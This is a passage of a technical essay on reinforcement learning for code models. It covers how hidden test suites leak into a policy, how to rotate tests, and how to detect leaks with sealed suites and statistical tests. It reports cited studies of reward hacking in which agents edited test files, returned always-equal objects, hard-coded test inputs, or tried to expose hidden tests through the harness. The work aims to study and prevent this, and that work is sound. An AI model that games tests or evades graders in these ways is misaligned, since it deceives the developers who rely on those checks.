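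A decline on new problems after many epochs doesn't prove that a code policy has learned about its tests, either. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, models did worse on new problems at 100 repeats, though there were no test suites to fit.

### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the two kinds of overfitting, researchers could train the same starting model in two ways, using the same 1,000 programming problems and the same number of rollouts and epochs. In one set of runs, each problem would keep the same 20 hidden tests throughout. In the other, each problem would get 20 fresh hidden tests each epoch from the same large bank. They would then grade both policies on new problems and on tests from the bank that had never affected a reward.

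The table shows invented results after 25 epochs, assuming that the untrained model does equally well on all three measures.

| Pass rate on | Fixed tests | Fresh tests in every epoch |
|---|---|---|
| the tests used for the latest reward | 90% | 80% |
| unused tests of the same problems | 80% | 80% |
| tests of new problems | 60% | 60% |

Under fixed tests, the 10-point gap between the first two rows comes from overfitting to the tests. The 20-point gap between the second and third rows comes from overfitting to the problems, which fresh tests don't prevent. Repeating the comparison with 5, 10, 50 and 100 epochs would show whether the two kinds of overfitting begin after different numbers of epochs.

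Real results would be harder to interpret because the second set of runs also has better coverage, with up to 500 different tests per problem over 25 epochs. If an error shows up on 5% of possible inputs, a random suite of 20 tests has a 36% chance of missing it. When a fixed suite misses the error, programs containing it can earn the reward in every epoch. The policy could then fail unused tests without having learned the content of any test. A third set of runs could control for this by grading every program on the same 500 tests with a pass-rate reward, which would make coverage equally broad without changing the tests.

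Using more problems also makes a comparison more precise. When Dai and colleagues compared two sets of 64 problems, the margin of error was about 7.5 points in either direction. With 1,000 problems in each set and otherwise similar data, it would be about 2 points.

### A budget of rewards per problem

Exposure, the number of rollouts per visit multiplied by the number of visits, is a better measure of reuse than epochs alone. A visit with 16 rollouts produces twice as many rewards as a visit with 8, but an epoch count treats them the same.

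| Run | Rollouts per visit | Visits | Rewards per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 16 | 1.6 | 26 |
| Chen and colleagues, when validation levelled off | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| The running example | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Chen and colleagues, full run | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Tan and colleagues, 25 repeats, if groups had 8 rollouts | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| Li and colleagues | 16 | 14 | 223 |

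The theory of reused holdout data can't set a practical limit on how often a problem is reused, because its guarantees for 20 tests are weak even after one epoch. Teams have to rely on experiments instead, and the mathematics results suggest only that visiting a problem 25 times doesn't necessarily harm performance on other problems.

Exposure also counts all rewards equally, although pass/fail rewards reveal little once nearly every rollout passes. In Chen and colleagues' run, the share of training weight on problems where at least seven of the eight rollouts succeeded rose from 16.0% at the start to 64.3% by the end. A team could save much of its budget by dropping problems once the policy solves them reliably.

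A team could use the saved rollouts on problems that the policy has not yet solved. When Chen and colleagues limited updates to problems with no observed successes, the model solved more problems on difficult benchmarks within 256 attempts than it had before training. This approach is riskier for code, where a task may stay unsolved because its tests reject correct programs, as in the software-repair study described earlier. If a team keeps returning to such a task, the policy may earn its first reward by guessing a detail that only the tests require.

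### Ten small groups or one large one

The running example could use 80 rollouts in a single epoch instead of 8 in each of 10 epochs, and the maximum leakage would be the same. But if the 80 rollouts form one group, the policy writes every program before any reward for that problem has changed it. With ten groups of 8, the rewards for the first group can influence the programs in the second.

Someone deliberately probing the tests doesn't need those intermediate updates. For example, they could write one program in advance to test each binary digit of the hidden input. A policy doesn't plan its programs this way, so it can build on an earlier success only if an update has made that success more likely.

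Suppose a guess that fits a hidden test appears in 1% of rollouts. Until the first success, the ten-epoch and single-group schedules are equally likely to produce it. If it first appears in the third of ten epochs, 56 rollouts remain after that epoch. The chance of seeing the guess again in those rollouts is 43% if its probability stays at 1%, and 68% if the update doubles it to 2%. Another success can then raise the probability further. With a single group, the only update comes after the last program, so training can't reinforce the guess again.

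One large update can still leak a lot. With a pass-rate reward, it can make many correct guesses more probable at once, much as the leaderboard attack combines random lists that were all written in advance. But the policy never gets to try the combination and be rewarded for it. It also can't build on legitimate improvements this way, so using a single huge group to reduce leakage has a serious drawback.

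Updates between visits also have the drawback of making the policy's answers less varied. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats training as a search for correct answers to the training questions and compares it with drawing the same number of samples from the unchanged starting model. The trained policy solved additional questions more and more slowly, and eventually it had solved fewer in total than the unchanged model. Its answers became less varied even on questions it had not solved. Because those questions had produced no correct answers to reinforce, the paper attributes this loss of variety to updates on other questions.

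Less variety should make the policy even less likely to try rare guesses about hidden tests, such as an unusual number. Common guesses, such as returning an empty list instead of nothing, appear early and can become more likely over many later epochs. Spreading 80 rollouts over ten epochs may therefore teach the policy mainly the test contents that are easy to guess.

The time between visits also matters. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved in every rollout and brought them back either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the model fell behind one that reviewed the problems immediately. Knowledge of particular tests probably fades between visits in the same way, so a policy could retain more from ten closely spaced visits than from ten spread over a long run.

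Qin and colleagues also report that 269 of 1,275 reviews of previously solved problems, or 21%, contained at least one failure. That figure alone is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model with a constant success rate of 97% would produce at least one failure in 22% of groups of eight. The comparison of delays is more convincing because both versions started from the same saved model.

When reviewed problems made up about 2% of the training problems, the average score on eight benchmarks that combine images and text rose from 60.25 to 64.06. A team that drops solved problems to save its exposure budget could therefore bring back a small sample of them.

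### What more variety might reward

If the number of rollouts is fixed, using each problem fewer times requires more problems. A team with 80,000 rollouts can give 80 to each of 1,000 problems or 8 to each of 10,000. The second option makes it much harder for a policy to learn any one problem's hidden tests, but it may favour a different way of exploiting the tests.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many training environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model thinks about what the grader will reward and acts on that.

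Of the 80,000 rollouts, a special case for one test suite can earn a reward in at most 80 under the first schedule and 8 under the second. A general habit of guessing what the tests are likely to check, and neglecting everything else, can earn a reward in all 80,000 under either schedule. Spreading the rollouts over more problems therefore cuts the practice each special case gets to a tenth but doesn't reduce practice of the general habit.

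*Physics of RL*, a blog post, presents a simple model of this competition. In each rollout, the policy either reasons about the reward or uses skills specific to the environment. Whichever approach succeeds more often becomes more common, and both improve with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can dominate if it starts with a higher success rate and the specific skill doesn't catch up quickly, or if reward-seeking improves much faster. Adding environments helps reward-seeking if what the policy learns about it in one environment transfers well to the others. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant.

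The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at the task doesn't make a reward-seeking rollout more successful. A commenter points out that arithmetic carries over well between environments without being reward-seeking. Sound programming does too, so training on varied environments should strengthen honest skill as well as general ways of pleasing a grader. Which it strengthens more may depend on how much the graders have in common, such as the gaps left by a shared test generator.

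Experiments on reward-seeking have had mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another, and later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. Both studies compared models before and after more reinforcement learning. They don't test the prediction about variety, which would require comparing models trained on fewer or more kinds of problems with the same amount of computation.

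## When should the hidden tests be changed?

A training team that runs short of new problems can keep the old ones and change their hidden tests. Test rotation means replacing or resampling a problem's tests during training. Once a test is removed, knowledge specific to it no longer helps the policy earn rewards, but the policy can still learn whatever the old and new tests have in common.

### Ways to rotate tests

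The simplest method is to keep a pool of tests for each problem that is larger than one suite. Each time the problem comes up, the training software draws a random subset from the pool and grades the whole group of programs on it. Suppose the team in the running example draws 20 tests per epoch from a pool of 200. Each test then contributes to 8 of the 80 rewards on average. Over ten epochs, about 26% of the tests are still used in two or more epochs, while 39% are used in one and 35% in none.

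A team can avoid these repeats by splitting the pool into ten suites of 20 tests and using a new suite in each epoch. Every test then affects the rewards of only one group. The weights may still hold information about the first suite during the second epoch, but that information helps the policy only where the two suites are alike. The pool lasts ten epochs, so a run of 14 epochs, like Li and colleagues', would need 280 tests per problem.

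The supply of new tests is practically unlimited if a program generates the inputs and a trusted reference solution computes the expected outputs. For X-Coder, Wu and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate random test inputs. Each program takes a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed always gives the same tests. The researchers wanted the tests to be reproducible, but a team could change the seed each time the policy visits a problem. A new suite would then require little more than running the generator and the reference solution.

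### Drawing 20 tests from 200

Suppose a program contains the right answers for 20 of the 200 tests and fails all the others. If those 20 tests are a fixed suite, the program always earns the all-or-nothing reward. If the software instead draws 20 of the 200 tests at random, the program earns the reward only when the draw is those same 20. The chance of drawing a test it passes is 20/200 for the first test, 19/199 for the second, and so on, which gives a chance of about 6 × 10⁻²⁸ for all 20.

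| Tests covered, out of 200 | Chance of passing all 20 drawn tests | Average pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 10% |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 50% |
| 150 | 0.2% | 75% |
| 180 | 11% | 90% |
| 195 | 59% | 97.5% |

A pass-rate reward gives much less protection because each additional special case raises the average reward by half a point, no matter how many tests the program already covers.

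Most programs that earn rewards are not lookup tables. A more realistic program handles 180 tests properly and fails the other 20. Adding a special case for one failing test raises its chance of passing a random draw from 10.9% to 12.2%. If the suite were fixed and that test were the only one in it that the program failed, the same special case would raise the reward from 0 to 1. Under random draws, a general fix that handles all 20 failing tests raises the chance to 100%, so training favours it much more strongly than the special case.

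The programs in a group should be graded on the same draw of tests, because otherwise GRPO can reinforce a program just for getting a lucky draw. If eight programs each fail the same 20 tests in the pool and each gets its own draw, at least one passes in about 60% of groups and receives a positive advantage despite being no better than the others. Wu and colleagues grade all eight rollouts on the same suite. They point out that if a faulty test lowers every program's score equally, its effect partly cancels when GRPO compares the programs.

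Sharing a draw weakens the theoretical guarantee, however. Blanc's limit on what random subsamples reveal assumes a separate draw for every reward. With separate draws from this pool, 80 pass/fail rewards could carry at most 46 bits about the tests, and the average gap between pool tests and fresh tests could be at most 28 points. When eight programs share a draw, their rewards count as a single answer with 256 possible values. Blanc's formula then allows more than eight bits per answer, so it is no tighter than the ordinary limit of one bit per reward. That limit allows 80 bits in total and an average gap of up to 37 points, the same as when all 200 tests are run every time.

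### What survives a change of tests

Changing a random generator's seed doesn't change which kinds of tests it tends to produce. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks every path separately, which is fast on random trees because their paths are short. On a chain of 100,000 nodes, where each node has at most one child, it takes about 5 billion steps. A generator of random trees will almost never produce a large chain, so the naive program can keep earning rewards however often the team generates new tests.

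Tests that language models write directly also miss faults. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) compares how well different models' tests find faults in programs. In one comparison, Qwen3-32B had the best overall result, 43.8%. Its tests found 52.2% of the faults that caused wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that made programs too slow. Newer models probably miss fewer faults, but a team that uses one model to write every suite will miss the same kinds of faults each time.

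The reference solution can also introduce patterns into the tests. If a problem accepts several answers and the reference always returns the smallest, every new test will require the smallest. He et al. found that 25.4% of their problems needed a special function to check whether different outputs were equivalent. Without such a function, rotating the tests doesn't hide the reference's convention.

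Rotating the hidden tests gives the least protection to easily guessed contents, which pass/fail rewards are most likely to reveal. Some tests can't change because they have only one form. For example, any good suite for a sorting function includes the empty list, and there is only one empty list. Rotation hides large random numbers much better, but a policy could hardly learn those from pass/fail rewards anyway.

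### How to build a large supply of tests

He et al. used GPT-4o to build tests for 26,600 contest problems. For each problem, the model wrote ten small inputs directly and then wrote functions that generate larger random ones. If a problem's answers fell into categories such as yes and no, it wrote a separate function for each category. It also described flawed solutions, such as a brute-force search, and wrote functions to generate inputs that would make them fail. A program the model wrote then discarded inputs that violated the problem's rules.

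To get the expected outputs, they ran up to eight human-written solutions. They accepted the outputs if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs, and kept the tests on which those two solutions agreed. The model cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

He and colleagues measured precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, on programs from a 14-billion-parameter model. Precision was 53% with only the directly written inputs, 73% with the random generators added, and 82% with the full set, which also included the functions aimed at flawed solutions. The share of correct programs that passed fell only from 97% to 95%.

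In RobustTests, a method by Zhang and colleagues, a language model writes many wrong solutions, and the software keeps those that pass some of the original tests and fail others. The model then writes inputs intended to make these programs fail. The software checks the inputs, recomputes the outputs with a reference solution, and groups the tests by which faulty programs they expose. It selects tests from every group so that near-copies don't fill the suite.

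Generating tests this way added about 1.5 points to the LiveCodeBench score, as did selecting tests from every group, and doing both added 2.4 points. A team could rotate the hidden tests by drawing a different test from each of these groups in every epoch, which would keep the suites similar in difficulty.

### The costs of new tests

New tests often have wrong expected outputs, but changing the suite every epoch makes random errors less harmful. Wu and colleagues report an error rate of 5.27% for outputs chosen by a vote among eight solutions written by a language model. At that rate, if errors are independent, about two-thirds of 20-test suites contain at least one error. If the suite is fixed, a correct program fails in every epoch on those problems. If each of ten epochs uses a new suite, a correct program passes in about a third of the epochs, and 98% of problems get at least one suite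 without errors.

Voting doesn't help with errors that recur across solutions. Increasing the votes from 4 to 16 raised Wu and colleagues' accuracy only from 94.4% to 95.1%, which suggests that the solutions often made the same mistakes. In a separate comparison with four votes, using two different models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.6 points. Filtering also leaves errors. Zhang and colleagues' checks rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but a manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted ones were invalid. At that rate, a correct program would pass 20 independent tests only 12% of the time.

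A team without a reference solution can check properties of the output. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a sorting example in which the checker confirms that the output is in order and contains the original numbers. This check would catch program B from the earlier sorting example as soon as an input contained a repeated number. But such checkers are hard for models to write. On Codeforces problems, 33.9% of Qwen3-32B's responses contained tests that the correct program failed. Reinforcement learning reduced a smaller model's rate to 19.1%.

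Suites of unequal difficulty also make the rewards noisier. If some suites catch a bug and others miss it, the same program passes in some epochs and fails in others. An unusually hard suite can make every program in a group fail, which wastes the visit. The average reward is harder to compare between epochs because it depends on the tests as well as the policy.

Rotating the hidden tests adds less computation than using a larger suite. Running 80 programs on 20 tests each takes 1,600 runs. Ten new suites of 20 tests add 200 runs of a reference solution, or 1,600 runs if eight solutions vote on the expected outputs. Running all 200 tests on every program takes 16,000 runs.

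### Writing tests during training

Some recent methods create tests while the policy trains. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them. At every step, the test model reads each program and writes new tests for it, and a reference solution corrects any wrong expected outputs in those tests.

Each program gets different tests, so scores within a group aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues reduce this difficulty by storing tests that earlier programs failed. Once a problem has stored tests, every program in the group runs on them, and the results determine half of each program's reward. The software removes a stored test when the policy's programs pass it. Without the stored tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on three benchmarks fell from 56.95 to 55.78, below the 56.23 it reached with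 fixed tests written by people.

The test model learned to catch at least one bug that the fixed tests had missed. A program for finding sets of three numbers handled duplicates incorrectly, yet passed both the human-written tests and those from the untrained test model. Later in training, the test model wrote inputs such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

Wang and colleagues also used the trained test model to write a fixed suite, and training on that suite gave an average score of 56.75. Changing the tests at every step added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, so most of the improvement over the human-written tests came from using better tests. Training lasted about three epochs, with 8 programs per visit to each problem, so little information about the tests may have leaked even when they were fixed.

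*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that adds tests only when the policy's programs reveal a need for them. One task asked for the largest value of a greatest common divisor, and the answer was 1 for both sample inputs, 3 and 7. The policy learned to return 1 for every input of the form 2^k − 1, which is wrong for 15. The system runs programs on new inputs and adds tests where the results disagree, without changing the rewards that earlier programs received. Over 60 training steps, it added tests 88 times, and the rate of such shortcuts on tasks with sparse test suites fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. These shortcuts exploited missing tests, so the result supports adding tests more than replacing old ones.

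A method that generates new tests can still depend on old ones. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single model writes both programs and additional tests, but the rewards for the new tests depend on which programs pass the original ones. Information about the original suite can therefore reach the weights. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) uses no expected outputs. It runs all the programs for a problem on the same generated inputs and scores them by how closely their outputs agree. This method has no hidden answers to leak, but a mistake that most of the programs share can earn a high score.

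### Rotation or a larger fixed suite?

A larger fixed suite catches more of the bugs that a small suite misses than rotating small suites does. In the earlier example of a bug that affects 5% of random inputs, if a fixed suite of 20 tests misses the bug, the buggy program earns the reward in every epoch. With rotating suites of 20, it earns the reward in only about 36% of epochs, so a correct program earns more over time. A fixed suite of 200 misses the bug in only about one in 30,000 problems.

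The larger suite is also harder to pass with a few special cases, but the tests stay fixed, so a special case that works once will keep working. Test errors are a bigger obstacle. At Wu and colleagues' error rate, only about one in 50,000 suites of 200 tests would be free of errors, which makes an all-or-nothing reward useless. At an error rate of 0.1%, 82% of suites would be free of errors.

Experiments give some support for stronger fixed suites. He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 problems, using either their own tests or an older set. The model trained with their tests solved 64.8% of 105 new problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 57.1% for the model trained with the older tests, a difference of eight problems. *Klear-CodeTest* also reports more sustained improvement on medium and hard problems with its generated tests than with the original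 ones. But when Zhang and colleagues rebuilt He and colleagues' method and limited each suite to about 40 tests, the rebuilt tests did no better than CodeContests+. None of these experiments compares rotation with an equally strong fixed suite over many epochs.

### A rule for choosing

The calculations above suggest a rule for choosing between these options. The rule comes from reasoning rather than experiment, and its thresholds are judgements. It uses the average number of rewards each test influences, which is the rewards per problem times the suite size, divided by the pool size. This average is 80 for a fixed suite and 8 for a pool of 200 in the running example.

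1. Check the error rate first. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a correct program passes at least half the time only if the suite size is below about 0.7 divided by the error rate. That allows 13 tests at 5.27% and 69 at 1%. A team that needs more tests should correct them or use a pass-rate reward.
2. If each problem will receive fewer than about 30 rewards, keep one suite and spend the effort on finding missing cases.
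3. With more rewards per problem, aim for a pool large enough that each test influences no more than about ten of them. For suites of 20, that means 160 tests for 80 rewards and 446 for the 223 rewards per problem in Li and colleagues' run. Use a separate suite in each epoch if there are enough tests, and random draws otherwise.
4. If the pool is less than about three times the size of a suite and its tests are reliable, run the whole pool every time. Small draws would lose coverage and hide little.
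5. If a generator and a trusted reference solution are available, generate new random inputs at each visit, but keep the important edge cases in every suite. Change the generator occasionally as well as its seed, because every suite it produces has the same gaps.

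## How can a training team detect a leak?

A team can measure how much its policy has learned about the hidden tests by setting some tests aside before training begins. Careful rewards and large test pools can limit leakage, but the team may still not know how much has occurred.

### A suite that never affects a reward

The team randomly splits each problem's tests into a reward suite and a sealed suite of equal size. The reward suite is used to compute rewards, and the sealed suite never affects them. At regular intervals during training, the team runs both suites on the same rollouts and records the gap between their pass rates. It also subtracts the untrained policy's gap, in case one suite is harder.

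The suites need to be the same size if a program has to pass every test. A program that has an independent 95% chance of passing each test will pass all 10 tests in a suite 60% of the time, but all 20 tests in a larger suite only 36% of the time. If halving the pool would leave too few tests for the reward, a team with a test generator can generate the sealed suite from a new seed instead.

If the policy has learned nothing about the reward suite, a program is as likely to pass only that suite as to pass only the sealed one, because the two suites were assigned their roles at random. A training team can therefore check for a leak with a simple statistical test.

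### Fifty problems against twenty

Suppose that after ten epochs the team samples one program for each of 1,000 problems, and 62% of the programs pass the reward suite while 59% pass the sealed suite. Of the 1,000 programs, 570 pass both suites, 360 fail both, 50 pass only the reward suite and 20 pass only the sealed one.

The paired sign test, which Sun and colleagues use to compare two versions of an agent, uses only the 70 programs whose results differ between the two suites. Without a leak, these should divide like 70 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 50 or more heads is about 0.0002, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 in either direction is about 0.0004. McNemar's test, a common approximation, gives 0.0003 for the second probability. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points.

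Pairing the results by problem greatly lowers the p-value. If the team treated the two pass rates as coming from separate sets of problems, the p-value would be about 0.17, because the variation between easy and hard problems would obscure the gap.

If the tests were split at random, this result would be strong evidence that the policy's programs fit the reward suite better than they fit other tests of the same kind. It wouldn't identify the affected programs, because some programs pass only one suite by chance. It also wouldn't show whether the policy had learned what the tests contain or what they omit, or whether the information came through the rewards.

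The gap before training affects how much of the 3-point gap to attribute to training. Suppose 45 of the untrained policy's programs passed only the reward suite and 35 passed only the sealed one. The gap then grew by 2 points, from 1 to 3, with a standard error of about 1.2 if the two measurements are independent. The final gap is still clear evidence of a leak if the split was random, but the amount of growth is uncertain. Sampling more programs per problem from both policies would make the growth estimate more precise.

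Programs written for the same problem tend to fail in the same way, so they are not independent evidence. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 47.6% of the 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. The 95% interval for that share is 36% to 61% when the calculation treats each problem as a unit. Treating every program as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 46% to 49%.

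Detecting a small gap takes many problems. If 7% of programs again have different results on the two suites, a team needs about 5,500 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than the 3,521 problems in Li and colleagues' training set. With 1,000 problems, the team has the same chance of detecting a gap of about 2.3 points. Testing after each of ten epochs raises the risk of a false alarm, but a threshold of about 0.5% for each test keeps the overall risk to about 5% or less.

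### When both suites miss the same errors

A random split can't reveal errors that both suites miss, such as program B's dropped repeats in the sorting example.

Near-copies of tests can also hide a leak. If they end up in both suites, a special case for one test may also pass its near-copy, so there may be no gap between the suites even if the policy has learned the tests' contents. Zhang and colleagues found that the roughly 100 tests per problem in their version of CodeContests+ were very similar to each other. A team can reduce the risk by grouping similar tests and assigning each whole group to one suite.

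To look for shared omissions, the team needs another sealed suite, written independently of the original pool. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) built held-out tests this way for the 30 large programming tasks in *SpecBench*, which range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests for a database check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while the held-out tests combine them in one query. Coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and held-out scores reached 100 points on some of the largest tasks. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

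Zhao and colleagues seem to go too far in interpreting the whole gap as reward hacking, because weaker models had larger gaps, and a program whose features don't work together may be a poor attempt rather than a hack. The agents could also read the visible tests, so these results don't measure leakage through rewards. When test suites differ by design, as these do, a training team needs to subtract the gap measured before training.

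*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* comes closest to following such a gap through training. Programs that passed its small suites but failed the larger ones didn't become more common, even when training lasted twice as long. For the longer runs, which used two model families, the paper tracked the share of groups where every rewarded program was wrong. The experiment could reliably detect an increase of 0.43 points per 100 steps for one family, but for the other it had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run. A flat curve is therefore informative only if the team also reports how small an increase it could have detected.

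The same experiment shows why a team should include every rollout. Across all its programs, the policy trained on the small suite passed the larger suite 50.0% of the time, close to the 50.4% for the policy trained on the larger suite. Counting only the programs that had passed the small suite raises the first figure to about 82%, which wrongly makes that policy look better than the other.

### Other warning signs

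Several other observations can suggest a leak, and some of them separate learned contents from learned omissions.

| Sign | Can reveal learned contents? | Can reveal learned omissions? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pass rate on the reward suite than on a random sealed suite | yes | only if the sealed suite tests what the reward suite omits | leaks through logs or other code |
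| Lower reward after the tests change | yes | only if the new tests cover what the old ones omitted | harder or faulty new tests |
| Failure on the same problem with changed constants | yes | rarely | a memorised solution |
| Values from hidden tests written into programs | yes | no | common values such as 0 and 1 |
| Success on a hidden test that contradicts the problem | yes | no | ordinary mistakes, tampering |

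A training team can check for a leak by replacing the hidden tests and seeing whether reward drops, which doesn't require a sealed test suite prepared in advance. The team should also grade an early version of the policy on the old and new tests. If its pass rate drops by the same amount, the new tests are probably just harder.

Changing a problem's constants can show whether a policy has memorised a solution. If a problem asks for products modulo 12,345, the team can change the modulus and sample new programs. A policy that still writes 12,345 has overfitted to the original problem. This isn't leakage, because the number was in the original problem statement.

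*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* uses a version that takes less work because it doesn't need new answers. It renames the trains in its logic puzzles and checks the model's original answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the original train names fails. By this check, GPT-5-mini took 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. In the controlled training run, a gap between the results of the ordinary and renamed checks appeared partway through and kept widening. The train names were in the prompt, so the model needed no hidden information to take these shortcuts.

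Reading a policy's programs can show directly that it has learned the contents of hidden tests, but only if the team compares any hard-coded values with those tests. In the X-Coder audit, for example, such values came from the visible samples. The team can count how often programs contain values that appear in the reward suite but not in the problem statement, then repeat the count with a sealed suite as a control. Common numbers should match both suites about equally often, so many more matches with the reward suite would point to a leak.

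### Tests that contradict the problem

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests from existing benchmarks so that no program could both pass them and follow the problem statement. One version changed a single expected output, such as 2 to 3, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. The agents could read the tests and were told to follow the statement if the two conflicted. With one changed output, GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-engineering tasks and 2.9% of the contest problems.

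When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the success rate on the software-engineering tasks fell to nearly zero. Most of the remaining successes seemed to come from programs written to tolerate unexpected tests.

A training team could adapt this design by changing one expected output in the reward suites of a few problems. If the policy passes those altered tests more often after training than before, it has probably learned the wrong answers from its rewards. An omission can't explain this, because the program has to produce a specific wrong answer to pass.

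The altered output has to be one that programs sometimes produce by chance, such as producing nothing when the problem statement clearly asks for an empty list. This method rewards the policy for disobeying the problem statement, so it belongs in a short experimental run, not in training a model that people will use.

Tests that contradict each other are better for detecting tampering. To pass them, models in the benchmark edited test files, returned objects that compared as equal to any string, or kept track of function calls and gave a different answer the second time.

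### Held-out tests compared with a language-model judge

The EvilGenie benchmark of Gabor and colleagues compared two ways to detect reward hacking: held-out tests and language models that read the finished programs. The researchers gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and let them read and edit the visible tests. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers classified seven as reward hacking, three as heuristics that didn't fully solve the problem, and four as honest attempts. Of the honest attempts, three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

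On problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking. The researchers concluded that held-out tests added very little to the judge. However, the judge comparison included only 12 examples of reward hacking, and the researchers didn't manually check every program that all the detection methods had passed.

This result concerns obvious cheating in individual programs. The agents were not trained on the tests, so the experiment could not measure gradual leakage. A program that returns nothing instead of an empty list looks innocent to a judge, even if the policy learned that convention from hundreds of rewards. The judges in EvilGenie saw the problem and the program but not the tests, so they couldn't have noticed that the program's convention matched the tests'.

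Held-out tests are also more useful for measuring an average than for judging one program. A program that fails some of ten held-out tests may seem to have exploited a leak when its programmer only missed an edge case. Across 1,000 problems, such mistakes should lower the pass rates on both suites about equally, so a slightly higher pass rate on the reward suite becomes visible even if nobody can say which programs caused it.

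Judges also do worse on more complicated work. The judges that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on software-engineering tasks. In one case, the judge accepted an agent's claim that its violation of the task preserved "backward compatibility".

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested how well models could detect exploits in 517 artificial records of coding sessions, about half of which contained one. The best model's detection score, which accounts for both missed exploits and false alarms, was 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several sessions. A team could therefore show a judge a whole group of rollouts at once. The team could also give the judge the hidden tests, as Khalifa and colleagues did when they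 used a language model to look for copied test values.

### How the measurement can mislead

A sealed suite begins to leak as soon as the team uses it to make decisions about training. Suppose 20 saved versions of a policy each have a true gap of 3 points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.83 points. If the team keeps the version with the smallest measured gap, its measured gap will average about 1.5 points. Stopping the run early or changing its settings because of the sealed results can have a similar effect. The team can avoid this by keeping another sealed suite and using it only once, after making all its decisions. The short-prompt check from the study of research agents may also help show whether someone has exploited a validation set.

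Faulty sealed tests can make correct programs look overfitted. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* lowered its figure for real bugs from 68.8% to 47.6% as its audit identified faulty tests and other causes of failure. A team should inspect a sample of the programs that pass the reward suite but fail the sealed tests before concluding that the policy has overfitted.

The gap also looks the same if hidden tests reach the policy through an error log or through the harness, the program that manages the model's prompts, tools and feedback. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) faced this risk because another language model rewrote the harness while the policy was training, and a rewrite could have inserted hidden tests into the prompt. The original harness blocked access to the hidden tests, and an automatic check rejected proposals to restore it.

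In the main run, Chen and colleagues inspected the code of five accepted harnesses and found no access to hidden tests. In a separate search without policy training, the check rejected all six proposed harnesses for trying to access them. The researchers caution that the inspection doesn't rule out leaks through other channels and that six rejections are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed. Even so, the rejected proposals show that a team can't assume an automatically edited harness will keep the tests hidden.

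A team can use timing to look for channels that a code inspection misses. The policy writes its first programs for a problem before it receives any rewards for that problem, so with a random split, a clear gap on those programs points to a channel other than those rewards. The team can also run the trained policy in a clean environment without the usual logs and tools. If the gap disappears, the information was probably in the prompt or the files, not the weights.

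A training team can also check for a leak by putting a random eight-digit number in one hidden test. If the number appears in a program the policy writes, it almost certainly came from somewhere other than the rewards.
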